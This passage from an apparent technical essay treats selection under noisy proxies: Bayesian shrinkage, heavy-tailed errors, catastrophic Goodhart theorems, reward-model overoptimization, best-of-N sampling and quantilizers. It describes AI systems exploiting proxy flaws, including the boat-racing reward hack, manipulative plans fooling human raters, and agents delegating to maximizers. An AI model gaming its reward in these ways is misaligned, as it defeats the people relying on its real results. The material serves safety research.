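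Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, favor adjusting in general, partly because it is often unclear which of these situations applies. They also object that the guarantee holds only on average over the prior. In one of their simulations, the prior was correct, but the agent reported a result only when the measurement was positive. The 90% intervals were badly wrong when the true value was somewhat below zero, and such cases were common enough to matter. At a true value of −0.5, for example, 13% of measurements were positive. This objection matters to a scientist who wants each reported interval to be trustworthy whatever the true value is. It matters less to an agent that trusts its prior and wants the best average result, since the errors in some cases cancel those in others.

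A wide prior assumes that the differences between actions are much larger than the noise. If true values did vary with a standard deviation of 10 and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the best of three actions would usually be far ahead of the others. The top raw score would then be too high by only 0.08 on average, and the wide prior's tiny correction would be exactly right. But if the standard deviation of the true values is only 1, an agent with the wide prior forecasts 1.19 for an action worth 0.60. Dawid held that when the classical answer is unreasonable, a Bayesian answer that agrees with it is unreasonable too, and that the fault lies in the prior.

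Selection makes such faults in the prior more harmful. In a comment sent for Senn's 2013 article, Dawid warned that choosing what to estimate after seeing the data can "enormously" inflate the result's sensitivity to the prior. Suppose a thousand actions are all worth 0, and each is scored with noise of standard deviation 1. Three agents use priors with mean 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 10. For an action picked in advance, each agent's forecast averages 0. But the top score averages about 3.2, and the agents' forecasts for that action average about 0.03, 1.6 and 3.2.

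A thousand scores would be enough to settle this disagreement, because their variance would be close to 1, while the second agent's prior implies a variance of 2 and the third agent's implies 101. Other assumptions are harder to check. In another of Senn's examples, the noise has half the variance of the prior, the top drug measures 3 and the others in its class average 1. If the class has a hundred drugs, the top drug's posterior mean is 1.0 when all the variance in true effects lies between classes, 2.0 when half of it does and 2.2 when a fifth does. The agent can't learn how much classes differ from the results of a single class, so it has to assume a figure.

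## When a higher score is worse news

When true values and errors are both normal, a higher score always means a higher posterior mean. With other kinds of error, the posterior mean can peak and then fall as the score increases. A Bayesian maximizer then skips the options with the highest scores and picks one with a more moderate score, without needing to randomize.

### Scores that are too good to be true

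Suppose the true values have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent's scoring method usually works well, with a normal error of standard deviation 0.5. In 1% of cases something goes wrong, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the error has a standard deviation of 10. The agent sees the score but not which kind of error it contains.

If the agent did know, it could use the shrinkage formula. The reliability is 0.8 for an ordinary error and about 0.01 for a wide one, so a score of 5 would imply an expected true value of 4 in one case and 0.05 in the other. Since it doesn't know, its posterior mean is a weighted average of the two:

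E[V | U] = (1 − *w*) × 0.8U + *w* × 0.01U,

where *w* is the probability of a wide error given the score. Before the agent sees a score, the odds against a wide error are 99 to 1. But a score of 5 is about 2,200 times as likely with a wide error as with an ordinary one, so after a score of 5 the odds are 22 to 1 in favor of a wide error. The same calculation for other scores gives:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
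|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a wide error | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4% | 38% | 96% | 99.9% |
| Posterior mean | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The posterior mean peaks at about 2.5, for a score of about 3.4. It then falls until the score reaches 6, after which it rises so slowly that a score would have to reach about 250 to match the peak. Among a thousand such actions, about ten have wide errors, and the top score is typically around 15. An agent that takes the action with the top score gets about 0.15 on average. The Bayesian maximizer usually takes an action that scored between 3 and 4, and gets about 2.4.

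*Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) gives everyday examples of this pattern. A lower price is better value until it is suspiciously low. A product test that shows a gain of 2%, give or take 1%, is persuasive, but a gain of 50% with the same margin of error probably means that someone set up the test wrongly.

Cunningham also gives a condition for when the posterior mean falls. If the true values are normal with mean 0 and variance τ², and the errors are independent of them, then

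E[V | U] = −τ² × (slope of ln *f* at U),

where *f* is the density of the scores. The posterior mean therefore falls wherever the graph of ln *f* curves upward. In the example this happens between scores of about 3.4 and 6, where the scores stop thinning out as quickly as a bell curve would. An agent with enough scores could find that region from a histogram, without knowing what the errors look like.

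### Which tail is heavier

The errors in this example are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. An error X is heavy-tailed if e<sup>*sx*</sup> × P(X > *x*) grows without limit as *x* grows, for every positive *s*, which means the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A normal distribution does not meet this definition, even with a standard deviation of 10, and neither does a mixture of two normal distributions. This is why the posterior mean eventually starts rising again. With truly heavy-tailed errors, it may never do so.

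Statisticians have long studied such cases as a problem of outliers, and Cunningham cites a 1961 paper by Bruno de Finetti as an early example. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review the results in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. When a prior and an observation disagree, a model built on normal distributions produces a compromise between them. With a prior centered on 0, an observation of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 for both, the posterior mean is 5, which is five standard deviations from either source. In heavy-tailed models, the posterior typically stays close to one source, and the other loses more of its influence as the conflict grows.

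If errors have heavier tails than true values, an extreme score is probably an error, and the agent returns to its prior. If true values have the heavier tails, the agent believes the score, and Mudd and colleagues' hybrid method suits this case. Cunningham agrees that the effects of product changes probably have heavier tails than sampling noise, but adds that mistakes in running the tests may have even heavier tails.

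Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, asked what happens when an agent selects harder for high scores without correcting them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) published the results as two theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The agent draws an action at random from those that score at least *t*, and the theorems describe how the action's expected true value, E[V | U ≥ *t*], changes as *t* rises. A *q*-quantilizer makes the same draw, with *t* set so that a fraction *q* of the base distribution passes. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

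The heavy-tail theorem has two further assumptions:

- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is extremely large, one of them is almost always responsible for it. Log-normal and power-law distributions qualify.
- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor. For some *p* > 1, *t<sup>p</sup>* × P(V > *t*) / P(X > *t*) goes to 0.

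Under these assumptions, E[V | U ≥ *t*] returns to E[V] as *t* rises. The agent ends up with actions that are no better on average than actions drawn without looking at the scores. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The light-tail theorem instead assumes that P(X > *t* + 1) / P(X > *t*) goes to 0 as *t* grows and that V has no upper bound. Normal errors meet the condition on X. Under these assumptions, E[V | U ≥ *t*] grows without limit.

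Both proofs depend on how much a higher true value helps an action pass the threshold *t*. An action worth *v* needs an error of at least *t* − *v*, so each extra unit of value reduces the error needed by one unit. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so the extra unit is a huge advantage. If the probability of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, an error above 9 is only 1.37 times as likely as one above 10, and an error above 99 is only 1.03 times as likely as one above 100.

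The proof of the light-tail theorem compares, for any number *c*, the actions worth less than *c* with those worth more than *c* + 1. The better actions need at least one unit less luck to pass, and the ratio of their chance of passing to that of the worse actions grows without limit as *t* rises. The share of passing actions worth less than *c* therefore shrinks to zero, and the average value of passing actions eventually exceeds *c*. Since *c* could be any number, the average grows without limit.

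With heavy-tailed errors, the advantage of any fixed true value disappears as *t* rises. The actions that pass have nearly the same mix of ordinary true values as those that fail, and the rest of the proof shows that exceptional actions don't change the average. Actions worth nearly *t* could pass with hardly any error, but V's lighter tail makes them too rare to affect the average, even allowing for their high value. An action could also pass by combining a fairly large value with a fairly large error, but a single huge error is much more likely.

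Exponential tails lie between these cases, because each extra unit of true value multiplies the chance of passing by a constant. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) works out all three cases for true values with a fixed maximum. Suppose half of a language model's answers are correct (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0). As the score rises, the chance that an answer is correct approaches 100% if the errors are normal. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, which has exponential tails, the chance levels off at e/(1 + e), or about 73%. If the errors follow a power law, it returns to 50%.

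The *AISC team report* shows that an agent can face heavy-tailed errors simply because it doesn't know how noisy each estimate is. In one of its simulations every error is normal, but the standard deviation is drawn for each action from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.3. The errors taken together are heavy-tailed because the largest ones come from unusually noisy estimates. The posterior mean peaks at a modest score and then falls back toward the prior mean, whether the true values are normal or uniform.

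The posterior mean can also have several peaks. In a case the team calls "Goodhart's rollercoaster", the errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1. If the true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a score of 0.4 probably belongs to an action worth about 0.4 with almost no error. A score of 0.6 probably belongs to an action worth about −0.4 with an error near 1.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N selection with pools of up to 65,536 actions. The true values had a standard deviation of 2 and the errors, in most cases, a standard deviation of 1, so the reliability was 0.8. With normal errors, the true value of the top scorer kept rising as the pool grew. In five of six cases with heavy-tailed errors (log-normal or Student *t*), it peaked in pools of about a hundred to a thousand and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked only around the largest pools. High reliability therefore doesn't protect an agent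 that selects from a large enough pool, because it describes typical errors and not extreme ones.

### The tails of reward models

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They had both models score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

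The small model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. The shape of the distribution was ambiguous for Starling's scores on random tokens. A search algorithm also looked for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one it found scored only about 2.6 points above the average, although Llama would practically never have written it.

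These are measurements of U, not X, because nobody knew the texts' true values. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, since heavy tails in X would normally show up in U.

They also tested the effect of a heavy tail by training a small language model on a reward with an added heavy-tailed term based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training included a standard penalty for departing from the original model. The model first wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual, and later wrote text full of them while its reward passed one billion.

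Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on the kinds of prompt they were built for. In their experiments, heavier tails appeared when they trained a model specifically to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Light tails in a sample of ordinary text may therefore be a poor guide to the scores that an optimizer can reach by exploiting such weaknesses.

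*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail of the scores separately for each prompt and selects less aggressively when the tail is heavy. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and it uses "heavy tail" in a different sense, to mean that many answers score close to 1. The method needs no checked answers, but the tail of the scores alone doesn't show whether high scores come from good answers or from errors.

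The 2024 measurements found no heavy tails in the errors. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true values, harder selection should keep improving the result, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that the true value eventually declines. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the true values, though they allow that a better search might have found heavy tails.

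### Errors that depend on the true value

Thomas and Kwa said from the start that independence was a strong assumption. Their example is an AI system that writes research plans for human experts to rate. More ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are harder to evaluate, so their ratings have larger errors. A reviewer of their post went further and called independence implausible in most of the cases that worry people. A careful expert may judge ordinary proposals well, but a proposal written with superhuman skill at manipulation could get a rating that has nothing to do with its quality. The reviewer did not expect such errors to behave like random noise.

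If V and X are independent, E[V | U ≥ *t*] is never below E[V], however heavy the tails, because a higher true value can only make an action more likely to pass the threshold. Without independence, hard selection can do worse than a random draw, even if the scores are unbiased at every true value.

A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that light tails are not enough to prevent failure either. The true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Actions worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other actions have no error. If every action had this normal error, the posterior mean would be one fifth of the score and would rise without limit. But in the counterexample, an action worth more than 1 is scored without error, so it scores above 5 only if it is worth more than 5. About one action in 3.5 million is worth that much, while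 about one in 190 is worth between −1 and 1 and scores above 5 through error. The actions that score above 5 are therefore worth only about 0.36 on average.

As the threshold rises, this average approaches 1, the most that a noisy action can be worth. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but noisy actions worth nearly 1 need the least upward error to pass the threshold.) Selection therefore stops helping at a modest level because the best actions are scored *more* accurately than the rest.

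Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for normal errors whose standard deviation σ depends on the true value. If the true values are bounded and σ is largest at a single one of them, the expected true value approaches the value where σ is largest as the score rises. The chance of an error of size *x* falls roughly as e<sup>−*x*²/2σ²</sup>, so when *x* is large, a small difference in σ matters more than any difference in true value. If the worst actions have the noisiest scores, as in Yudkowsky's example, hard selection picks those actions. In some simulations of this case, best-of-N selection did worse than choosing at random. In one case where selection failed, the scores still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

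*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the independence assumption and reaches a milder conclusion for light tails. If V and X are jointly normal, the posterior mean is a straight line with slope

(Var V + Cov(V, X)) / Var U.

This is positive whenever the true values vary more than the errors, even if better actions tend to get more pessimistic scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* concludes that when both tails are light, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect. This cannot hold for every kind of dependence, because the counterexample also has light tails. In a jointly normal model, the amount of noise is the same at every true value, which rules out the kind of dependence that causes the harm in the counterexample. For light-tailed true values and heavy-tailed errors, the paper gives an example in which selecting too hard lowers the true value, at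 a rate inversely proportional to how heavy the error's tail is.

When developers can check true values afterward, they can study the top scores directly and need no assumption about independence. Let Q(*r*) be the average true value of answers at rank *r*, where *r* runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The best of N answers has a rank below *r* only if all N answers do, which has probability *r*<sup>N</sup>. The expected true value of the answer chosen by best-of-N sampling is therefore

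∫₀¹ Q(*r*) N*r*<sup>N−1</sup> d*r*.

Gui and colleagues use this formula to show that the expected value can fall as N grows only if Q decreases somewhere. At N = 64, the top 1% of answers get about half the weight, so a reward model can rank answers well overall and still fail in best-of-N sampling. For answers that are either right or wrong, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a test for when a larger pool is likely to do harm, based on the upper tails of the two groups' scores.

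In one experiment, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, accuracy did not show a statistically clear decline as the pool of answers grew. The clearest failure came on the harder set, when one reward model was given the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked with a pool of four answers and was six percentage points lower with 256. The 1% of answers that this model scored highest were 5.4 points more accurate than average when it was given the questions, and 3.1 points less accurate than average when it wasn't.

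Gui and colleagues also examined 65 combinations of task and reward model in a public data set with 32 answers per prompt. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. But Yu and colleagues found a decline on grade-school mathematics using pools of up to 512 answers, so the result depends on the models and the size of the pool.

No finite sample can rule out a failure further up the ranking. Gui and colleagues show that a failure confined to the top fraction δ of answers can change the average result by at most Nδ times the range of true values, where N is the number of answers in the pool. A failure in the top 0.01% therefore has almost no effect in a pool of 100 but could dominate the result in a pool of 100,000.

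An agent that learns its error model from past cases faces the same difficulty. In the example with 1% wide errors, a sample of fifty past errors has a 60% chance of containing no wide ones. An agent that fitted a normal distribution to such a sample would estimate a typical error of about 0.5 and expect an action with a score of 5 to be worth about 4, when the correct figure is 0.2.

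## What a quantilizer guarantees, and from what knowledge

A quantilizer avoids having to learn an error model from too few cases, but only if its base distribution γ rarely produces bad actions.

### The exact rule

A *q*-quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score and takes them from the top until their total probability under γ reaches *q*. It then draws one of them at random, choosing each action *a* with probability γ(*a*)/*q*. If the last action takes the total past *q*, that action gets only the remaining probability. All lower-ranked actions get zero.

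Suppose γ describes how often traders use each of four strategies, and *q* is 10%:

| Strategy | Proxy score | Probability under γ | Probability under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2% | 20% |
| B | 8 | 5% | 50% |
| C | 6 | 13% | 30% |
| D | 3 | 80% | 0% |

A and B are ten times as likely as before. C straddles the cutoff and gets the remaining 30% of the probability. The average score rises from 3.8 to 7.8, while a maximizer would always choose A and score 10. With *q* = 1 the quantilizer copies γ, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions that γ can produce.

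When actions tie at the cutoff, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) orders them arbitrarily, while *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to γ. Under either convention, no action is more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under γ, and both of Taylor's theorems depend on this limit.

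An agent can apply the rule without listing every action. It draws N actions from γ, scores them, keeps the best *q*N and picks one of those at random. Commenters on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggest sampling from a language model that imitates safe behavior and scoring the samples with a reward model.

The same limit holds for this shortcut. Each of the N draws produces action *a* with probability γ(*a*), and any one draw has at most a 1/(*q*N) chance of being the final pick. The total probability of *a* is therefore at most N × γ(*a*) × 1/(*q*N) = γ(*a*)/*q*. Best-of-N sampling is the case where *q*N = 1, so the best of 100 answers has the same cost guarantee as a 1% quantilizer. Its average score is slightly lower. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of 100 averages 0.990 and the exact quantilizer 0.995.

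### Taylor's two theorems

Let *c*(*a*) be a cost that the proxy leaves out. It can be any function of the action that is never negative, and the agent knows nothing else about it. Write Q for the quantilizer's probabilities. Taylor's first theorem follows directly from the limit on them:

E<sub>Q</sub>[*c*] = Σ Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (γ(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = E<sub>γ</sub>[*c*]/*q*.

The inequality needs *c* to be non-negative, because multiplying a negative cost by a larger probability would make the sum smaller.

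The second theorem is that the *q*-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any rule P that offers the same protection, meaning that E<sub>P</sub>[*c*] ≤ E<sub>γ</sub>[*c*]/*q* for every non-negative cost *c*. The proof uses a cost that is 1 for a single action *a* and 0 for all others. Its expected value is P(*a*) under the rule and γ(*a*) under the base distribution, so the protection requires P(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q* for every action *a*. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score within these limits because it gives the top-scoring action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

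Suppose γ gives equal probability to 10,000 actions, one of which has a hidden cost of 100. Drawing from γ has an expected cost of 100/10,000 = 0.01. A 1% quantilizer draws at random from the 100 top-scoring actions, so its expected cost is 1 if the bad action is among them and 0 otherwise. A maximizer incurs the full cost of 100 if the bad action has the highest score. *Embedded Agency* compares using a quantilizer to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one.

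If 100 of the 10,000 actions are bad, the same calculation gives no useful guarantee. The base distribution's expected cost is then 1, so the quantilizer's expected cost can be as high as 100. It reaches that limit if the 100 bad actions are also the 100 top scorers, which could easily happen if they all exploit one flaw in the proxy.

### From an average error to a quantilizer

Taylor also derived quantilization from a different starting point. Suppose the designer knows only that the proxy U is accurate on average for ordinary actions, meaning that E<sub>γ</sub>[|U − V|] ≤ *k*. The agent can draw an action from any distribution P or do nothing, which is worth 0. The maximin choice has the highest expected true value in the worst case, over all true values V consistent with this bound.

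In the worst case, V is never above U, because an action worth more than its score would use up some of the permitted error and could only help the agent. So we can treat the error *c* = U − V as non-negative, with an average under γ of at most *k*.

A cost of *c*(*a*) on one action adds γ(*a*)*c*(*a*) to that average and lowers the agent's expected value by P(*a*)*c*(*a*). The most damaging place for the cost is therefore the action with the highest ratio P(*a*)/γ(*a*), and concentrating all the permitted error there gives

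guaranteed value = E<sub>P</sub>[U] − *k* × (highest ratio P/γ).

By the second theorem, no rule whose highest ratio is 1/*q* has a higher expected score than the *q*-quantilizer. The best rule is therefore a quantilizer, with *q* chosen to maximize E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − *k*/*q*. If this maximum is negative, the agent should do nothing.

Suppose the 10,000 actions have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and *k* = 0.01. One action could then be overrated by 100.

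| Rule | Average score | Worst-case loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy γ | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 14% quantilizer | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 1% quantilizer | 0.995 | 1.00 | −0.005 |
| Take the top scorer | 1.00 | 100 | −99 |

With evenly spread scores, the best *q* is √(2*k*), or about 14% here. Compared with a 14% quantilizer, a 1% quantilizer raises the average score by only 0.065 but makes the possible loss 14 times as large, so in the worst case it would be worse than doing nothing. If *k* were above 0.5, no rule could guarantee a positive value.

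Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a similar result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by assuming a limit on the number of false rewards. Their agent moves among states that pay rewards between 0 and 1, and a fraction *f* of the states may report a false reward. They also assume that high rewards are common, with at least half the states truly worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with a reported reward of at least 1 − √*f* and stays there. In the long run, its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 1 − (1 − √*f*)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the shortfall is at most about 0.06.

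### Why the agent draws at random

An agent with a single estimate of each action's expected true value gains nothing by randomizing over actions, as *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* states in a theorem. A maximin agent can gain from randomizing because it considers a whole set of possible true values, and which of them is worst depends on the probabilities it gives its actions.

Suppose two actions both score 1, γ gives each a probability of one half, and *k* = 0.5, so one of them might be worth 0. If the agent takes either action for certain, it might choose the worthless one, so it can guarantee only a value of 0. If it tosses a coin to choose, its expected value is 0.5 whichever action is worthless. But an agent that considers each action equally likely to be the worthless one expects 0.5 whether or not it tosses a coin.

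Randomizing helps only if the errors are already fixed when the action is chosen. It would be useless against an opponent who could see the chosen action and then spoil it. It would also be pointless if the errors were scattered at random, as Everitt and colleagues point out. They compare quantilization to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, which is fast on most lists but very slow on a few orderings. Programmers shuffle the list in case someone supplies one of those orderings.

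Everitt and colleagues argue that proxy errors often behave as if someone had placed them to do harm. They cite an AI system that was trained on a boat-racing game and learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points and losing every race. The system found this flaw by searching for a high score, though nobody had put it there to defeat the system. One of the answers to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* similarly justifies the worst-case assumption as a simplified model of an optimizer that maximizes true value plus error. The answer's author is not happy with this justification, because under slightly different assumptions it would seem fine to take the action at the 99th percentile of the ranking instead of sampling at random.

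Under Taylor's assumptions, always choosing the action at the 99th percentile is no safer than choosing the top scorer, because all the permitted error might be on that one action. In the example with 10,000 actions, either choice risks a loss of 100. Drawing from between the 90th and 99th percentiles is worse than drawing from the top 10%, because the average score is lower and each action in the range is about 11 times as likely as under γ instead of 10, which raises the worst-case expected loss. Cutting off the top makes sense only for an agent that knows something more, such as that the proxy becomes less accurate as scores rise.

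Other ways of staying close to γ give weaker protection. Carey notes that many algorithms maximize a weighted sum of the proxy and a measure of similarity to human behavior. Such an algorithm may settle on one action, so its worst case is as bad as a maximizer's. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalize the average logarithm of P/γ, known as the KL divergence. A model could copy γ 99% of the time and otherwise take one action that γ takes once in 10,000 draws. Its KL divergence would be only 0.04, against 4.6 for a 1% quantilizer. But it would take that action about 100 times as often as γ does, so its worst case would be about as bad as the quantilizer's.

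### What the designer has to know

Commenters on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* say quantilization suits a designer who can easily specify a safe way of acting but knows nothing about the hidden cost except that it is never negative. The designer therefore needs a base distribution that is safe on average and must be able to tolerate 1/*q* times its expected cost.

The usual proposal for γ is to record how people do the task and train a model to imitate them. A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* asks how anyone could know that such an agent is safe without running it many times and risking its most dangerous behavior. Even many runs could miss the danger, since if one action in 10,000 is disastrous, 10,000 draws have a 37% chance of never producing it. The long record of what people have done is better evidence, but it covers people rather than the imitation. If the imitation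 is ten times as likely as people to take a disastrous action, the quantilizer's limit is also ten times as high.

The designer also has to decide what counts as a separate action. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice where one action leads to a good state and a great many lead to a corrupt one. An agent that picks an action at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while an agent that picks one of the two states at random ends up there half the time. One commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* gives his children points for trying new foods, and often argues with them over whether a trivial change makes an old food new. He wonders whether an AI system could similarly fill the top of the ranking with minor variations on one dangerous plan. It could if it wrote the list itself, but a quantilizer draws from what people would do, so the variations count only in proportion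 to how often people would use them.

The base distribution γ must also make it unlikely that the agent will hand the task to a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation would be bizarre under γ. The theorem applies to building a maximizer as it does to any other harmful action, so the risk is at most 1/*q* times the risk under γ. But if γ is a broad distribution over programs instead of a model of human behavior, programs that build maximizers may make up most of the top *q* fraction.

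How small *q* has to be depends on the task. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they chose the best of 512 answers, a rule that can make a wrong answer up to 512 times as likely. That limit is informative only if the model's ordinary error rate is below one in 512. One of the answers to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* contrasts stacking blocks, where a 99th-percentile human performance is good enough, with curing cancer, where people rarely succeed. If successful plans made up one billionth of γ, a quantilizer would need a *q* of about one billionth to choose mostly among them, and the limit on its expected cost would be about a billion times γ's expected cost. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting optimization is worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and not only the harmful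 part.

The limit also covers only a single choice, and MIRI reports that quantilizers do poorly when they choose repeatedly. An agent that makes two choices, each with *q* = 12.5%, can make a particular pair of actions 8 × 8 = 64 times as likely as under γ. If it ranked whole pairs and drew once, the factor would stay at 8. Separate draws are safe if the costs of the two actions add, since each cost then rises by a factor of at most 8. But the harm may come from the combination of actions. Taylor imagines a trading program that buys or sells one share each minute, with both choices equally likely under γ, while another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as a program. A million trades could encode a dangerous AI system even though each trade is at most twice as likely as under γ.

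### Hidden costs and hidden benefits

The remaining assumption is that everything the proxy leaves out is a cost. Carey asked what happens when the left-out effects can also be good. He assumed that the average error under γ, E<sub>γ</sub>[X], is at most *k*, with overestimates and underestimates allowed to cancel. The rule with the best guarantee then depends on which kind of hidden effect has a limit:

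| Hidden effects of any one action | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit at most *b*, cost unlimited | Quantilizer | E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − *k*/*q* − *b*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
| Cost at most *L*, benefit unlimited | Maximize U, or copy γ | The larger of max U − *L* and E<sub>γ</sub>[U] − *k* |
| Both unlimited | Copy γ | E<sub>γ</sub>[U] − *k* |

When *b* = 0, the top row is Taylor's guarantee, but even small hidden benefits weaken it. For a 1% quantilizer with *k* = 0.01, the worst-case loss is 1 when *b* = 0, about 2 when *b* = 0.01, and 100 when *b* = 1. Small benefits spread over many ordinary actions can offset a large cost on a few others, so a low average no longer shows that γ's costs are low.

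If hidden benefits have no limit, those of the actions below the quantilizer's cutoff might offset a cost of *L* on every action above it. The quantilizer then loses as much as a maximizer would and has a lower score. If costs are unlimited too, its loss can be arbitrarily large. Any rule other than γ has this problem, because it must take some action more often than γ does and another less often. A huge cost on the first action and a matching benefit on the second leave γ's average unchanged.

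Carey reasons that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions, but must then demonstrate them. Quantilization therefore suits tasks where people's ordinary conduct already avoids the serious harms that the proxy misses, and where departing from that conduct would not lose a large benefit that the proxy also misses. The scores must also differ enough to justify the risk. If they ranged only from 0.50 to 0.51 in the example with *k* = 0.01, copying γ would give the best guarantee.

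A designer can allow for hidden benefits by counting only the overestimates. If the average of max(X, 0) under γ is at most *k*, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − *k*/*q*, however large the benefits are. Taylor's condition on the average absolute error works the same way. But *k* may be very large even when γ looks harmless.

Taylor herself raised the worry that most ordinary actions might, through long chains of consequences, turn out either very good or very bad. Suppose half of them have a hidden cost of 1,000 and the other half a hidden benefit of 1,000. Ordinary behavior then breaks even on average, but the average overestimate, which doesn't subtract the benefits, is 500. The limit for a 1% quantilizer is therefore 50,000, far more than any action could cost. If the scores are unrelated to these effects, the top 1% will contain the same mix as the rest,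 and the quantilizer will also break even. People cannot foresee the effects, so their choices don't favor either kind. A superintelligent system might be able to foresee them, and if its proxy happened to reward the harmful ones, it could choose actions with the hidden costs and lose the benefits that offset them in ordinary behavior.

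## When a good error model makes quantilization redundant

A quantilizer needs no account of where the errors lie, but it often passes over the best action. An agent that could estimate how overrated each action is would seem to have no reason to accept that loss. The argument for this conclusion has four premises:

1. The agent has a probability distribution for the true values given everything it knows, including that γ is safe on average.
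2. That distribution deserves trust.
3. Expected true value is the right standard for judging a choice rule.
4. The errors do not respond to the agent's choice rule.

Under these premises, each action has a posterior mean V̂(*a*) that doesn't depend on the rule the agent uses to choose. A rule that takes action *a* with probability P(*a*) has an expected true value of Σ P(*a*)V̂(*a*). This is an average of posterior means, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A quantilizer matches the Bayesian maximizer's expected true value only if every action it might draw has that highest posterior mean.

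Philosophers and statisticians know this argument well. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2021) calls it persuasive and notes that it justifies random choice essentially only for breaking ties. He also quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who found it hard to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin." In *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, Shao (2025) describes the usual view that a coin is only one of many equally good ways to break a tie. Kasy (2021), in *Statistical decision theory cannot justify randomization or pre-registration for experiments*, applies the same theory to scientific experiments, where researchers assign treatments at random to balance unobserved differences between groups.

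### What the premises exclude

The premise that the agent has a distribution given everything it knows is stronger than it looks. The *AISC team report* suggests that the prior would have to contain everything the designer knows about where the link between U and V might break. This includes moral rules such as "don't kill people", which the designer may never have thought of as facts about errors.

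The safety of γ is also hard to express as a distribution. Suppose γ gives equal probability to 1,000 actions, and we know from long experience that their average hidden harm is 0.01, for a total of 10. If the harm is unrelated to the scores, each action has an expected harm of 0.01 and the agent can ignore it. If all the harm comes from the top-scoring action, that action is overrated by 10. A quantilizer's guarantee requires only the average, but a Bayesian also has to judge how likely each distribution of the harm is.

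An agent that ignores what it knows about γ can do great harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which random behavior is safe but a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy causes a catastrophe. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random it would do little damage, because even getting a change accepted takes considerable skill. The theorem applies to an agent that takes its proxy at face value. A Bayesian maximizer with the right error model would know that random behavior was safe in that world, and would depart from it only for something with a higher expected true value.

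The argument does not apply to an agent with a poor error model, because its distribution can't be trusted and it has only replaced one imperfect proxy with another. It also does not apply when the designer would accept a lower expected true value for a better worst case, or when opponents or anyone else adapt to the way the agent chooses, because the errors then respond to its choices.

### The price of randomizing

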